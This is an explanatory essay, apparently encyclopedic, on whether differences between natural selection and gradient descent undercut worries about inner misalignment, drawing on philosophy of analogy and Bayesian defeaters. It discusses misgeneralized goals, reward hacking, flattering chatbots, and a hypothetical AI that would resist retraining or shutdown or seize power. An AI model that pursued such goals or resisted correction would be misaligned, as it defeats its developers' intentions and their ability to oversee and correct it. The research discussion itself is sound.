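# Does the failure of the evolution analogy defeat worries about inner misalignment in AI?

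## Inner misalignment and the comparison with evolution

Inner misalignment is a possible failure of AI training in which the finished system pursues a goal different from the one its developers meant to instil. Researchers often explain the idea by comparing AI with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people today use contraception and eat food that makes them ill. If selection for reproduction produced creatures that want other things, training an AI towards one goal might produce a system that pursues another. Critics answer that AI training works quite differently from natural selection, and some conclude that the worry itself is misplaced.

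### How training shapes a model

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns a piece of text into a guess about what comes next. Billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine the details of the calculation. Developers choose a score, called the training objective, and a computer searches for parameter values that improve it, so nobody sets the values by hand.

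In the first stage of training the model predicts text. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might follow (strictly, to every token, which may be only part of a word). The score here is a loss, and lower is better. If the model gave the word that really came next a probability *p*, the loss is usually −ln *p*: about 1.61 when *p* is 0.2, and 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. A method called gradient descent then works out, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter were slightly larger, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

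new θ = old θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. The computer repeats this step over an enormous amount of text. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, sees no conceptual difference between this kind of tuning and fitting a straight line through data points.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model now writes whole answers or carries out tasks, and each result gets a score, called the reward, from a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check such as software tests. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters again to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely.

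In both stages, the score depends on the model's outputs. Two models that gave the same outputs throughout training would get the same score, even if quite different internal processes produced those outputs.

### A goal that fits only the training data

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named the problem of inner alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and illustrated it with a maze. Developers train an agent by giving it 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so a rule that gave 1 point for reaching something red would have produced the same scores. The developers then put the agent in a new maze, where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors.

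The agent may go to the blue door, as its designers hoped. It may wander and reach nothing, which is an ordinary failure of skill. Or it may steer expertly through the maze to a red object, in which case it has a misgeneralized goal. Such a goal matches the intended one in training but diverges from it in new situations, while the system stays competent. Researchers call situations unlike those in training "off-distribution".

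A badly chosen training objective is a different problem. Suppose the developers want the agent to leave the maze but award a point each time it touches a door. An agent that stands at the first door and keeps tapping it has learned exactly what they rewarded. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want, and a better scoring rule would fix it. In the red-door example, the scoring rule was correct, but the agent never had to tell doors from red things during training.

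Hubinger and colleagues made the same distinction. They called the gap between what programmers want and the training objective the outer alignment problem, and the gap between that objective and the system's own goal the inner alignment problem. They defined the inner problem narrowly, to cover only a trained system that itself searches through possible actions or plans and picks those that do well by some internal standard. They named such a system a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*) and contrasted it with a bottle cap, which a designer has optimized for holding water in but which does not optimize anything itself. They also acknowledged that they did not know whether a system needs this kind of search to pursue a coherent, unsafe goal. Many later writers use "inner misalignment" more loosely, for any trained system whose goal differs from the one its developers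 meant to give it.

It is not always clear whether a model's unwanted behavior comes from a faulty training objective or from a goal that departed from a sound one, as with chatbots that flatter their users. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discuss these chatbots in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that such a model has acquired something like a basic drive to flatter, when its developers wanted it to help. They also note that training often reinforced flattery. To that extent the objective was at fault, so the chatbots are weaker evidence that a model trained on a sound objective can acquire a different goal.

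### Natural selection as the precedent

Natural selection works on populations. Individuals differ, some of the differences pass from parent to offspring in the genes, and genes that help their carriers reproduce become more common. The measure of success is inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and through relatives who share those genes. For example, an animal shares half its genes with each of its own offspring and a quarter with each offspring of a full sister. If it gives up one offspring so that the sister can raise three more, it loses one half and gains three quarters, so its inclusive fitness rises.

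Almost no organism aims at genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a squirrel, which stores nuts because it has an urge to. Storing them as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring would require a far more sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive winters before any such brain existed. Yudkowsky and Soares explain human taste in the same way. Natural selection could more easily produce genes that tied pleasure to sweetness than genes that tied it to a concept of nutrition, and while sugar was scarce the two had much the same effect. Sweetness was a proxy, a stand-in that tracked fitness in the old environment but no longer does.

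The evolution analogy lines this history up with AI training, part by part:

| | Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Process | natural selection | gradient descent |
| Standard of success | inclusive genetic fitness | the training objective |
| Product | people with motives of their own | a model, perhaps with goals of its own |
| Early conditions | the ancestral environment | the training data and tasks |
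| New conditions | contraception, cheap sugar | use in the world after training |

Hubinger and colleagues used the comparison with evolution to explain their terms. Evolution corresponds to the training process, and the human brain to the mesa-optimizer. On their account, plants only carry out routines that selection has fixed, while people pursue goals and can therefore do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. People do not generally care how common their genes are in the population, so when they pursue their own goals in new ways, they can do badly by evolution's standard. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of choosing not to have children. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they warn that it will not survive intense scrutiny and promise more careful arguments later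 in the paper.

Yudkowsky relied more heavily on the evolution analogy. Item 16 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, holds that training an AI very hard on an exact objective does not give it that objective as a goal it will keep pursuing in new circumstances. His evidence is that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, although selection optimized for it alone, and he calls this "the only case we know about". He also sees deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again. A limited search takes the first solutions it finds that perform well, and he thinks those will not pursue the objective for its own sake.

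*You Don't Get What You Train For*, the fourth chapter of the 2025 book, is devoted to the idea. Its conclusion is much stronger than anything in the 2019 paper. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The supplement compares the people who build AI today to natural selection rather than to an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. Soares argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small deviation in a weak AI can become a large one as the AI grows more capable. He compared this to the taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat healthily until people invented Oreos and Doritos.

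The comparison also appears in Hanada's 2026 book of lecture notes for undergraduates. The book first explains inner alignment without using the comparison. A model's own objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data, just as a classifier can learn "white means dog" from a set of pictures in which that rule happens to work. Hanada then offers humans as "a famous example", writing that people act for pleasure, love and curiosity, which once went together with leaving more offspring.

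### The separate claim about sudden jumps

Human history also serves as evidence for a second claim, about speed. In his 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicted that some AI system will at some point begin to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that the good behaviour its developers instilled will break down at the same time. He called this the "sharp left turn".

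The argument rests on an asymmetry between abilities and goals. A false belief leads to failed predictions in almost any task, so many different kinds of training push a system towards the same accurate ways of thinking. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere. Steven Byrnes notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, that Yudkowsky had already made this point in *AGI Ruin*. In item 15, just before the item on goals, Yudkowsky expects fast gains in capability to break many safeguards at once. He cites humans there too, since most of our technology, including contraception, arrived in one burst far too quick for natural selection to respond to.

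Critics tend to attack both claims together. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the burst in human capabilities to culture. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time natural selection makes one. In other animals, nearly all of that learning dies with the individual. If humans pass on just one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge builds up roughly 100,000 times faster than selection could add to it. AI developers already spend most of their computing power on training the model itself, so Pope sees no untapped gain of that size available to an AI. He does allow that progress could still become very fast if AI systems take over AI research.

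Pope's explanation is plausible, but it addresses how quickly an AI's abilities improve, not which goals it learns. The agent in the maze walks to the red object without any leap in its abilities. Conversely, an AI could improve abruptly and keep exactly the goals its developers wanted. Both questions matter, because a sudden jump in abilities would give people less time to notice a misgeneralized goal and so make it more dangerous. But answering one question does not settle the other, and Pope himself addresses the claim about goals in a separate section with its own argument.

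### The skeptic's inference

Much of the skeptical case about goals starts from ground that nobody disputes. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, list several ways in which gradient descent is unlike natural selection, and they suspect that some of these make genuine friendliness less likely in an AI than it was in humans. Skeptics draw the opposite moral. Their reasoning, set out in steps, runs as follows:

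1. Natural selection and AI training differ. Selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning, while gradient descent acts directly on the network that produces the behaviour. The genes also have room for far less information than training can put into a network. And developers, unlike natural selection, can choose the data and rewards and step in when something goes wrong.
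2. So the human case tells us little about what goals AI training will produce.
3. So AI systems are unlikely to end up with misgeneralized goals.

Not every critic goes as far as step 3. Pope concludes from the differences that evolution gives no reason to expect extreme misgeneralization in AI, which is step 2. He does expect alignment to carry over well as AI improves, but he defends that with examples from machine learning. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) go further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that gradient descent is more like the learning a human brain does during life than like evolution, and they point out that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. "You do get what you train for," they conclude, reversing the chapter's title. This is step 3, and they reach it with the help of a second analogy, between training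 a model and bringing up a child.

The differences in step 1 are real and may well be large enough to support step 2. The question is whether step 3 follows from step 2, that is, whether the failure of the comparison with evolution is itself a reason to think misgeneralized goals are unlikely.

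## What the human example is meant to prove

If the evolution analogy fails, how much that weakens worries about inner misalignment depends on how much they relied on the analogy. People who write about AI use the human example in at least four ways: as proof that inner misalignment can happen, as a data point for estimating how likely it is, as an illustration of a mechanism they argue for on other grounds, and as one premise in a longer argument. The same writer often switches between these uses without saying so.

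### Proof, sample, illustration, premise

The human example supports the modest claim that a process can select very hard for X and still produce something that wants Y. One genuine case is enough to prove this is possible. Most animals make poor cases because, like the squirrel, they could not aim at genetic fitness in the first place. People make a better case because anyone can now read how natural selection shaped us, and hardly anyone has responded by taking up genetic fitness as a goal. Differences between natural selection and gradient descent don't weaken the claim, because it is about optimization in general. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 blog post that rejects almost everything else people draw from the comparison, accepts this claim.

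But few people deny that a system trained on a reward can fail to pursue it. Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) is a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI. The pessimist says human evolution refutes the idea that a system trained on a reward will pursue that reward, and the optimist immediately agrees that the idea is foolish. She thinks developers can sometimes get what they train for, depending on the goal and the method, and that researchers can find out when. The human example shows that one process went wrong, which isn't enough to show that AI training will.

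People reach that further conclusion by treating the human case as a sample. Davis's pessimist calls it our only example of an optimization process that produced general intelligence, and expects the same result again. One example is weak evidence even when the cases are alike. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate from few trials, the chance of a repeat after s occurrences in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). One occurrence in one trial gives 2/3, far below the near-certainty in the 2025 book. And if AI training is too unlike natural selection to belong in the same class, the human case can't be counted as a trial, and used this way it provides almost no evidence.

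A sample of this kind also becomes less useful as direct evidence comes in. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares it to reasoning about wars. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, so that is a sensible first guess about the next war. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that the war between Russia and Ukraine has caused fewer than a million, when estimates for that war exist. In 2005, a broad comparison with evolution may have belonged in anyone's best guess about AI, but researchers can now train models and watch how they behave in new situations.

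Writers who use human evolution as an illustration rely on a separate argument, the one behind the red-door example, that different goals can earn the same score in training. If developers reward a model for truthful answers to questions they can check, they may get a truthful model, or one that tells the truth only when people can check. Similarly, an early human who wanted as many descendants as possible and one who wanted only sex with fertile partners might have left equally many children. A reader's comment under *The Evolution Argument Sucks* notes that the abstract argument doesn't refer to evolution, and that evolution is one piece of evidence for it. If the comparison fails, these writers lose a vivid example but keep their argument. A bad illustration can still mislead, though. The post objects to people presenting the comparison as an accurate guide to AI and then calling it a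 metaphor when challenged.

When the human example is one premise among several, how much its failure weakens the argument depends on what the premise asserts and what else supports it. Readers of the 2025 book disagree about how much the book's argument depends on the example.

### Two readings of the 2025 book

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the moral philosopher Will MacAskill reads the fourth chapter as basing its argument that alignment is difficult on the human example. In his summary, nobody who knew only how natural selection works could have predicted that humans would invent birth control or sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, and neither serves genetic fitness. The chapter concludes, he says, that a superintelligence's goals will be just as unpredictable and just as far from what its makers intended.

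MacAskill grants that the comparison gives a layperson the gist of AI training and shows that developers do not automatically get what they trained for in situations unlike the training data. But he denies that it is much evidence of how hard the problem is, because natural selection was not an attempt to make creatures that would maximize fitness in new environments, whereas developers will try to make AI systems that behave as intended in new situations, with tools that selection lacked.

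Sucralose is an odd choice of example in any case. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that cheap sugar led people to eat in ways that harm their health and fertility. Sucralose partly repairs the damage, so it brings human behaviour closer to what fitness requires. Nor does eating it take up so much time that anyone fails to have children.

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, thinks MacAskill leaves out most of the book's argument. In his reconstruction, Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution, together with examples from AI, to support a limited premise: the link between a system's training and its eventual preferences is complicated, and nobody understands it well. All that follows from this is that alignment is not trivial. The stronger conclusion needs further premises about the complications:

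- Some are hard to spot, and some are hard to patch.
- Some affect behaviour only after the AI has done a great deal of thinking and learning.
- Some appear only after the AI has reflected on itself and corrected itself, or after AIs have built new AIs.

If all this is true, nobody could realistically remove every complication with today's level of understanding. Gillen cites Yudkowsky and Soares, who say they would warn only against fools building such a system if the complications all showed up early and had easy solutions.

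On this reading, the developers' tools matter to whether people can spot and patch complications, but not to the first premise, which is about what a single training run produces before anyone inspects the result and makes changes. Gillen thinks the strange behaviour of current language models shows that present methods of spotting and patching do not work well. He also concedes that the chapter gives only brief support for the claim that complications are hard to spot, and none for the claim that they are hard to patch.

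Others in the discussion objected that very few readers would find Gillen's version in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for a general audience and did not carefully separate a single training run from the whole process of development. If they meant the narrow claim, they needed to explain how it applies to real training, in which developers check intermediate results and adjust the training. Gillen replied that a general reader could work out the missing explanation. If faulty goals are hard to detect from behaviour, and fixes often fail to carry over to new situations, then checking and adjusting will not be enough.

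MacAskill's reading is probably closer to the book's text, but Gillen has the better argument. In Gillen's version, losing the comparison with evolution weakens the first step only a little, because the examples from AI support that step too. The argument depends mostly on the complications that appear late, and human history is relevant again there, because contraception and cheap sugar arrived long after the drives whose effects they changed.

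Another participant in the discussion explained why that timing might matter. Early humans had few options and could barely alter their surroundings. Their descendants have many more options, including new ways to satisfy a drive without its original effect. An AI that gained real power would go through a similar change, and developers could not convincingly simulate it beforehand, just as a psychologist could not test how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy. The example comes from human history, but the claim about testing is about AI and does not depend on gradient descent working like natural selection.

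### What natural selection selects for

Some skeptics dispute the human example itself. Kaj Sotala, who has written on AI risk and psychology, argues that it is misleading to say that evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness. On his account, selection favours particular traits, which vary with circumstances, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. For example, dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, because birds found them harder to see, and light moths became common again once the air cleared.

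Sotala makes the point with a breeder who likes pale moths. Suppose one gene controls colour, with a light and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder keeps all 36 of the palest moths, 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest. If each of these passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation has 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of the light version is 5,400/120, or 45, and that of the dark version is 2,600/80, or 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, so it would be strange to call fitness the goal, and the arithmetic would be the same if birds did the choosing.

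Selection does not even reliably raise the average fitness of a population. Sotala uses an example from a textbook in which bushes evolve trunks. The first trees shade their neighbours and take their water, so trees spread. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and spend energy on wood instead of fruit, so the population leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

On this view, selection gave humans many separate desires, including for sex, children and their children's safety, and people still have them. Limiting family size is not new either. Anthropologists who studied the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Parents have always weighed children against other things, and most people still want them. In one study from 2022, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. Sotala is mildly hopeful because he thinks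 training an AI to care about human values looks more like selecting humans to care for their young, which worked, than like optimizing them for fitness. He is wary of the comparison, though, and thinks there are more direct arguments for worry.

The AI researcher Leo Gao accepted most of Sotala's biology but disputed what follows from it. A breeder chooses a colour first, and that choice determines the fitness of each gene. In the wild, soot and birds determine which colour helps a moth survive and reproduce, and the colour of the population follows. So it is reasonable to say that wild moths undergo selection for survival and reproduction, with colour as the means. A changing target is also common in AI. When a program learns Go by playing against other versions of itself, a trick stops earning rewards once its opponents learn to counter it.

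Gao pointed out that the worry never required the old desires to vanish, since the same desires can persist while their effects change. Sotala then distinguished two claims. The weak claim is that a trained system's behaviour may depart from what its trainers intended by some unknown amount once circumstances change. The strong claim is that human history shows the departure will be so large that the original goal becomes unrecognizable. Sotala accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one. Gao replied that he had only ever had the weak claim in mind.

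Gao and Sotala still disagreed about how much new behaviour old desires can produce. Gao noted that curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, yet for most of history they could not lead anyone to eradicate a disease. Then, very suddenly on an evolutionary timescale, they led people to wipe out smallpox. Sotala replied that an ancient listener would have understood that motive and might have cheered. An AI's makers would have little to fear if its behaviour changed only in ways they would recognize and welcome.

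Part of this dispute is about how to describe what evolution selected for. In the ancestral environment, selection for parental care and selection for fitness were largely the same process. Davis's optimist uses this to suggest that humans were a success, because people selected to mate, hunt, make allies and avoid disease went on to want those things. But having more than one description available is a problem for AI developers, because it doesn't help them to learn afterwards that an unwanted tendency was "really" what the training selected for.

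### Human numbers and human motives

Jacob Cannell goes further than Sotala in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He keeps fitness as the standard and argues that humans meet it extremely well. He puts humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes. If intelligence usually broke the link with reproduction, he would expect to find ruins left by earlier species that became intelligent and stopped reproducing, and there are none. Most people never think about fitness, but he considers their indirect drives good design, because a brain running on about 20 watts would do badly if it tried to calculate its fitness from first principles.

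Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023) uses a still broader standard, under which whatever exists now is whatever was good at coming into existence and lasting, including rocks and ideas as well as genes. Grace thinks humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading through the galaxy, but also a large chance of destroying itself. She finds it surprising that a set of rough urges from 200,000 years ago has worked out so well.

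Their critics' first objection was to how they measure success. Within a species, selection favors genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. A commenter on Cannell's post imagined a gene A that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A will spread to every member of the species, even if the species then dies out, and gene B will disappear. So a large population doesn't show that selection produced what it selects for. Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species, and that a measure can't be right if a gene could succeed on it by driving its species to extinction.

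The more important objection for AI is that population growth is weak evidence that people want what selection favoured. Staying alive and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so people with all sorts of aims would have invented farming and medicine, and their numbers would have grown. An AI with a misgeneralized goal might also survive, copy itself and spread across the galaxy. As one reply to Grace observed, her reasoning supports the claim that AI will be good at surviving, but not that it will do what people trained it to do.

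Soares had already drawn attention to motives in his "sharp left turn" post. He argued that humans did not start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness once they could reason about their genes. Instead, they invented condoms, which let them enjoy sex without having children. Cannell answers that contraception is at least 5,000 years old and did not stop the population from exploding. He adds that critics miss the point when they single out one mechanism and ignore the overall result.

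In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks readers two questions. The first is whether they would let someone replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that did the same job for their genes more efficiently. The second is whether almost everything they valued about their children would be gone if the children moved their minds into computers and left their DNA behind. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would answer yes to both, but most people would answer no.

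Soares takes the thought experiments to settle only that humans do not literally maximize fitness. He also holds a more contested view, that a future run by an AI that cared about goodness the way humans care about fitness would contain little of value. On the savannah, loving your children and spreading your genes came to much the same thing, but technology has separated the two. He imagines an AI inventing "goodness-condoms", ways to satisfy its own drives without producing any of the good those drives once brought about. The thought experiments do not establish this second view, because they show a gap between what people want and what selection favoured, but not how wide such a gap would be in an AI.

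In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), Cannell debated a critic who writes as TekhneMakre. During the debate, TekhneMakre concluded that humans cannot strictly be misaligned with evolution, because evolution does not plan and has no preferences about the long-run future. He instead proposed the term "selection-misalignment": a process selects strongly for X and produces a capable planner that pursues Y. He thought the original argument survived in this better form. Cannell held that only results so far should count, and that predictions that humans will one day abandon their DNA assume what the pessimist needs to prove.

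In the same exchange, Cannell qualified his optimism by noting that he was speaking of humanity as a whole, in which the odd desires of individuals average out. That protection would be gone if one AI could suddenly take over the world. It would be like a single medieval person acquiring overwhelming magical power. He gave a 50 to 90% chance that the world this person made would still score reasonably well on fitness. He acknowledged that such odds would mean a high risk of disaster, but he thinks a sudden takeover by one system is unlikely. So even on the most favourable account, the human record is reassuring only if power stays spread among many AI systems.

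### Whether fitness-seeking humans would be better news

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, questioned whether human indifference to genes should alarm us about AI. Natural selection adjusts genes according to the behaviour they produce, much as AI training adjusts parameters. If people had turned out to care only about preserving their genes, the matching prediction would be that AI training produces systems that care only about preserving their own parameter values. Such systems would have every reason to resist being retrained or switched off. If that finding would have been worse news, it seems backwards to treat people's actual indifference to their genes as bad news. Garfinkel suspected that his argument was a little sophistical and was not sure he endorsed it.

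The argument works only if genes stand for parameters. Hubinger and colleagues instead matched genetic fitness with the training objective. In their version, people who cared only about fitness would correspond to an AI that cared only about its training objective, which would be a good outcome if the developer had chosen a good objective. Both comparisons are natural, but they support opposite conclusions from the same fact about humans.

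Garfinkel prefers to look at specific behaviours that were selected against. Genes that led people to set themselves on fire did not last, and people strongly want to avoid burning. Killing is a harder test, because selection sometimes favoured it. On high estimates, the average human ancestor killed about a quarter of a person, yet most people are deeply reluctant to kill. This reluctance varies from person to person, and strong incentives can overcome it. It also seems weaker for methods that did not exist in the ancestral environment, such as drone strikes, than for hitting someone with a rock. Garfinkel gave the human record a B-minus as evidence that rewarding peaceful behaviour would produce peaceful AI. Someone who replied to his post thought even that was generous, unless AI systems learn in circumstances much like those of early humans.

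## What follows when an analogy fails

If natural selection and AI training differ in ways that matter, we can infer less about the motives of AI systems from human motives. Philosophers who study analogy and evidence have tools for working out whether anything more follows.

### How analogies support conclusions

In an argument from analogy, we conclude that a less familiar case, the target, probably has some feature because a more familiar case, the source, has it and the two are alike in other known ways. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from Thomas Reid. In 1785, Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living things inhabit them as well.

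Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out arguments from analogy in a table with one column for each case. Each row shows a similarity between the cases, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Each column shows connections within one case, such as a causal link between having a moon and supporting life. In the evolution analogy, the connection that matters is in the evolution column, where something about natural selection led to people who want things other than genetic fitness.

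The number of similarities does not show how good an analogy is. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically the same way as "is the same length as", said of lines. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of equal length do too, because this shared logic has nothing to do with gathering in groups.

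Differences can be just as irrelevant. Hesse held that an analogy fails if the target lacks something essential to the source. On her account, the analogy between heat and a fluid became unacceptable when physicists discovered that heat is not conserved. Bartha finds this rule too strict, because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so a mathematician might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The guess is correct even though rectangles and boxes differ in their number of dimensions, a basic geometric difference.

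Bartha's test has two steps. The person making the argument first explains the connection in the source, which for rectangles means giving the proof. The critic then looks for something that the connection depends on and the target is known to lack. If the critic finds one, it is a critical disanalogy, and the argument fails. To apply this test to evolution, a critic has to identify what made human motives diverge from genetic fitness and show that AI training lacks it. Observing that evolution took millions of years or that brains are made of cells isn't enough.

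Some differences even strengthen an analogy's conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But cold is bad for life, so the analogy makes life on ancient Mars more plausible than life on Mars today. Anyone who lists differences between natural selection and AI training therefore has to explain how each one affects the risk.

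Even a critical disanalogy does not show that the conclusion is false. If none of the features Reid listed had anything to do with life, his argument would be worthless, but Mars might still have life. David Hume wrote that every departure from similarity reduces the evidence in proportion. But weaker evidence for life on Mars is not evidence that Mars is lifeless, which would have to come from studying Mars itself.

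### Undercutting and rebutting

Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning it can justify a conclusion that new information later overturns. The idea came into modern philosophy from the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that special circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists, even when the facts fit the standard definition of one. The philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses an example about swans to distinguish two ways a conclusion can be defeated.

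A birdwatcher has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not. His statement is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think her conclusion is false. Then Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, because it is a reason to doubt that Herbert's statement is good evidence about the colour of swans. It is not evidence about their colour. An incompetent ornithologist can still be right by accident, and Herbert is right, since Australia has black swans.

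After hearing Simon, the birdwatcher can reasonably go back to thinking that all swans are white, but her reason is the white swans she has seen, not Herbert's incompetence. If she had never seen a swan, Simon's remark would leave her with no view about their colour. If a traveller had also shown her a black swan, she should still believe that some swans are not white, whatever she thinks of Herbert. Pollock states the general rule that a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it.

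Defeat can also be partial. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, counts both a reduction in support and a complete loss of it as defeat. If Simon had said only that Herbert is careless, Herbert's word would still be some evidence for what he says.

A single fact can also undercut and rebut at once. If Simon had said that Herbert always lies about birds, Herbert's statement would have become a reason to think that all swans *are* white. So it matters what a critic has shown about AI. Showing that gradient descent is unlike natural selection only undercuts the human example. To rebut the worry about inner misalignment as well, the critic needs evidence that gradient descent has a feature that keeps a model's goals close to the intended ones, which the difference from natural selection alone does not provide.

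### The same distinction in numbers

Probability theory shows how far each kind of defeater should move someone's estimate. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. In their MIT course notes, Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, give the rule for changing the odds in the light of new evidence:

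new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference.

Orloff and Bloom work through a medical test for a disease that one person in 200 has. The test is positive for 99% of people who have the disease and 2% of people who do not, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 50. It raises the odds of disease from 1:199 to about 1:4, or a 20% chance. Now suppose the laboratory discovers that it mixed up the samples. The positive result's ratio becomes 1, and the patient's chance of having the disease goes back to 1 in 200. A negative result from a properly handled sample would have a ratio of 0.01/0.98 and would lower the chance to about 1 in 20,000. The mix-up only undercuts the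 positive result, whereas a negative result would rebut the diagnosis, so a doctor who learns of the mix-up has no reason to put the patient's chance below 1 in 200.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that current training methods will give some advanced AI system a dangerous misgeneralized goal. They give the evolution analogy a likelihood ratio of 3, other theoretical arguments 2, and experiments on trained models 4. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by these ratios gives odds of 24 to 9, or about 73%.

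| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| analogy only | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| analogy, theory and experiments | 24 to 9 | 73% |
| theory and experiments | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| theory, experiments and new contrary evidence (ratio 1/3) | 8 to 27 | 23% |

If the analogy fails completely, its ratio becomes 1 and this person's estimate falls from 73% to 47%. Someone who had relied on the analogy can't ignore a drop that large, but the theory and experiments still support an estimate of 47%. Lowering it to 23% would take separate evidence against the claim, with a ratio of 1/3, and returning it to 10% would take a ratio of 1/8. If the analogy fails only partly, so that its ratio drops from 3 to 1.5, the estimate falls to 57%.

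How much an estimate of the risk should fall also depends on what it was based on. Someone who went from 10% to 25% only because of the analogy should return to 10%, while someone who never relied on it should keep their estimate unchanged. These people could agree that the analogy is worthless and still disagree about the risk.

While defending his post about the "sharp left turn", the predicted sudden jump in AI abilities, Pope explained why a failed analogy gets a ratio of 1 rather than something lower. On his reading, Soares thinks the sudden growth in human abilities was almost certain if optimization tends to produce such jumps and very unlikely otherwise, which would give a huge ratio. Pope thinks human culture made the jump almost certain either way, so the ratio is about 1. He reasons similarly about goals. Even if learning systems simply did what their training taught them, modern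 people would behave differently from their ancestors, because they have learned from different experiences.

The human case counts against misgeneralized goals in AI only if people's indifference to genetic fitness is less likely when AI training produces such goals than when it doesn't. Garfinkel's tentative argument about genes and parameters gives some support for this. The usual differences between evolution and AI training do not, because they only explain why humans would have become indifferent to fitness whether or not AI training produces misgeneralized goals.

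The calculation makes two simplifications. First, it treats the content of an analogical argument as a single statement that could have a likelihood ratio, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear whether the content fits into one. Second, it treats the pieces of evidence as independent. Orloff and Bloom explain that ratios can be multiplied only if the evidence is independent both when we assume the claim is true and when we assume it is false. If two pieces are the same evidence in different words, multiplying their ratios counts it twice.

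### What the skeptics infer

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that forecasts of the speed of AI progress should not refer to evolution, even as an illustration, if we understand what caused the sudden growth in human abilities and that cause does not apply to AI development.

Pope explains this with a story about engineers who want to build very reliable cars. Someone warns them that their cars will start to explode as they become more powerful, although no prototype ever has. The warning is based on an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes exploded. The engineers find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Pope concludes that other carmakers can learn practically nothing from the company, because the explosions didn't come from a general tendency that would affect anyone who builds cars.

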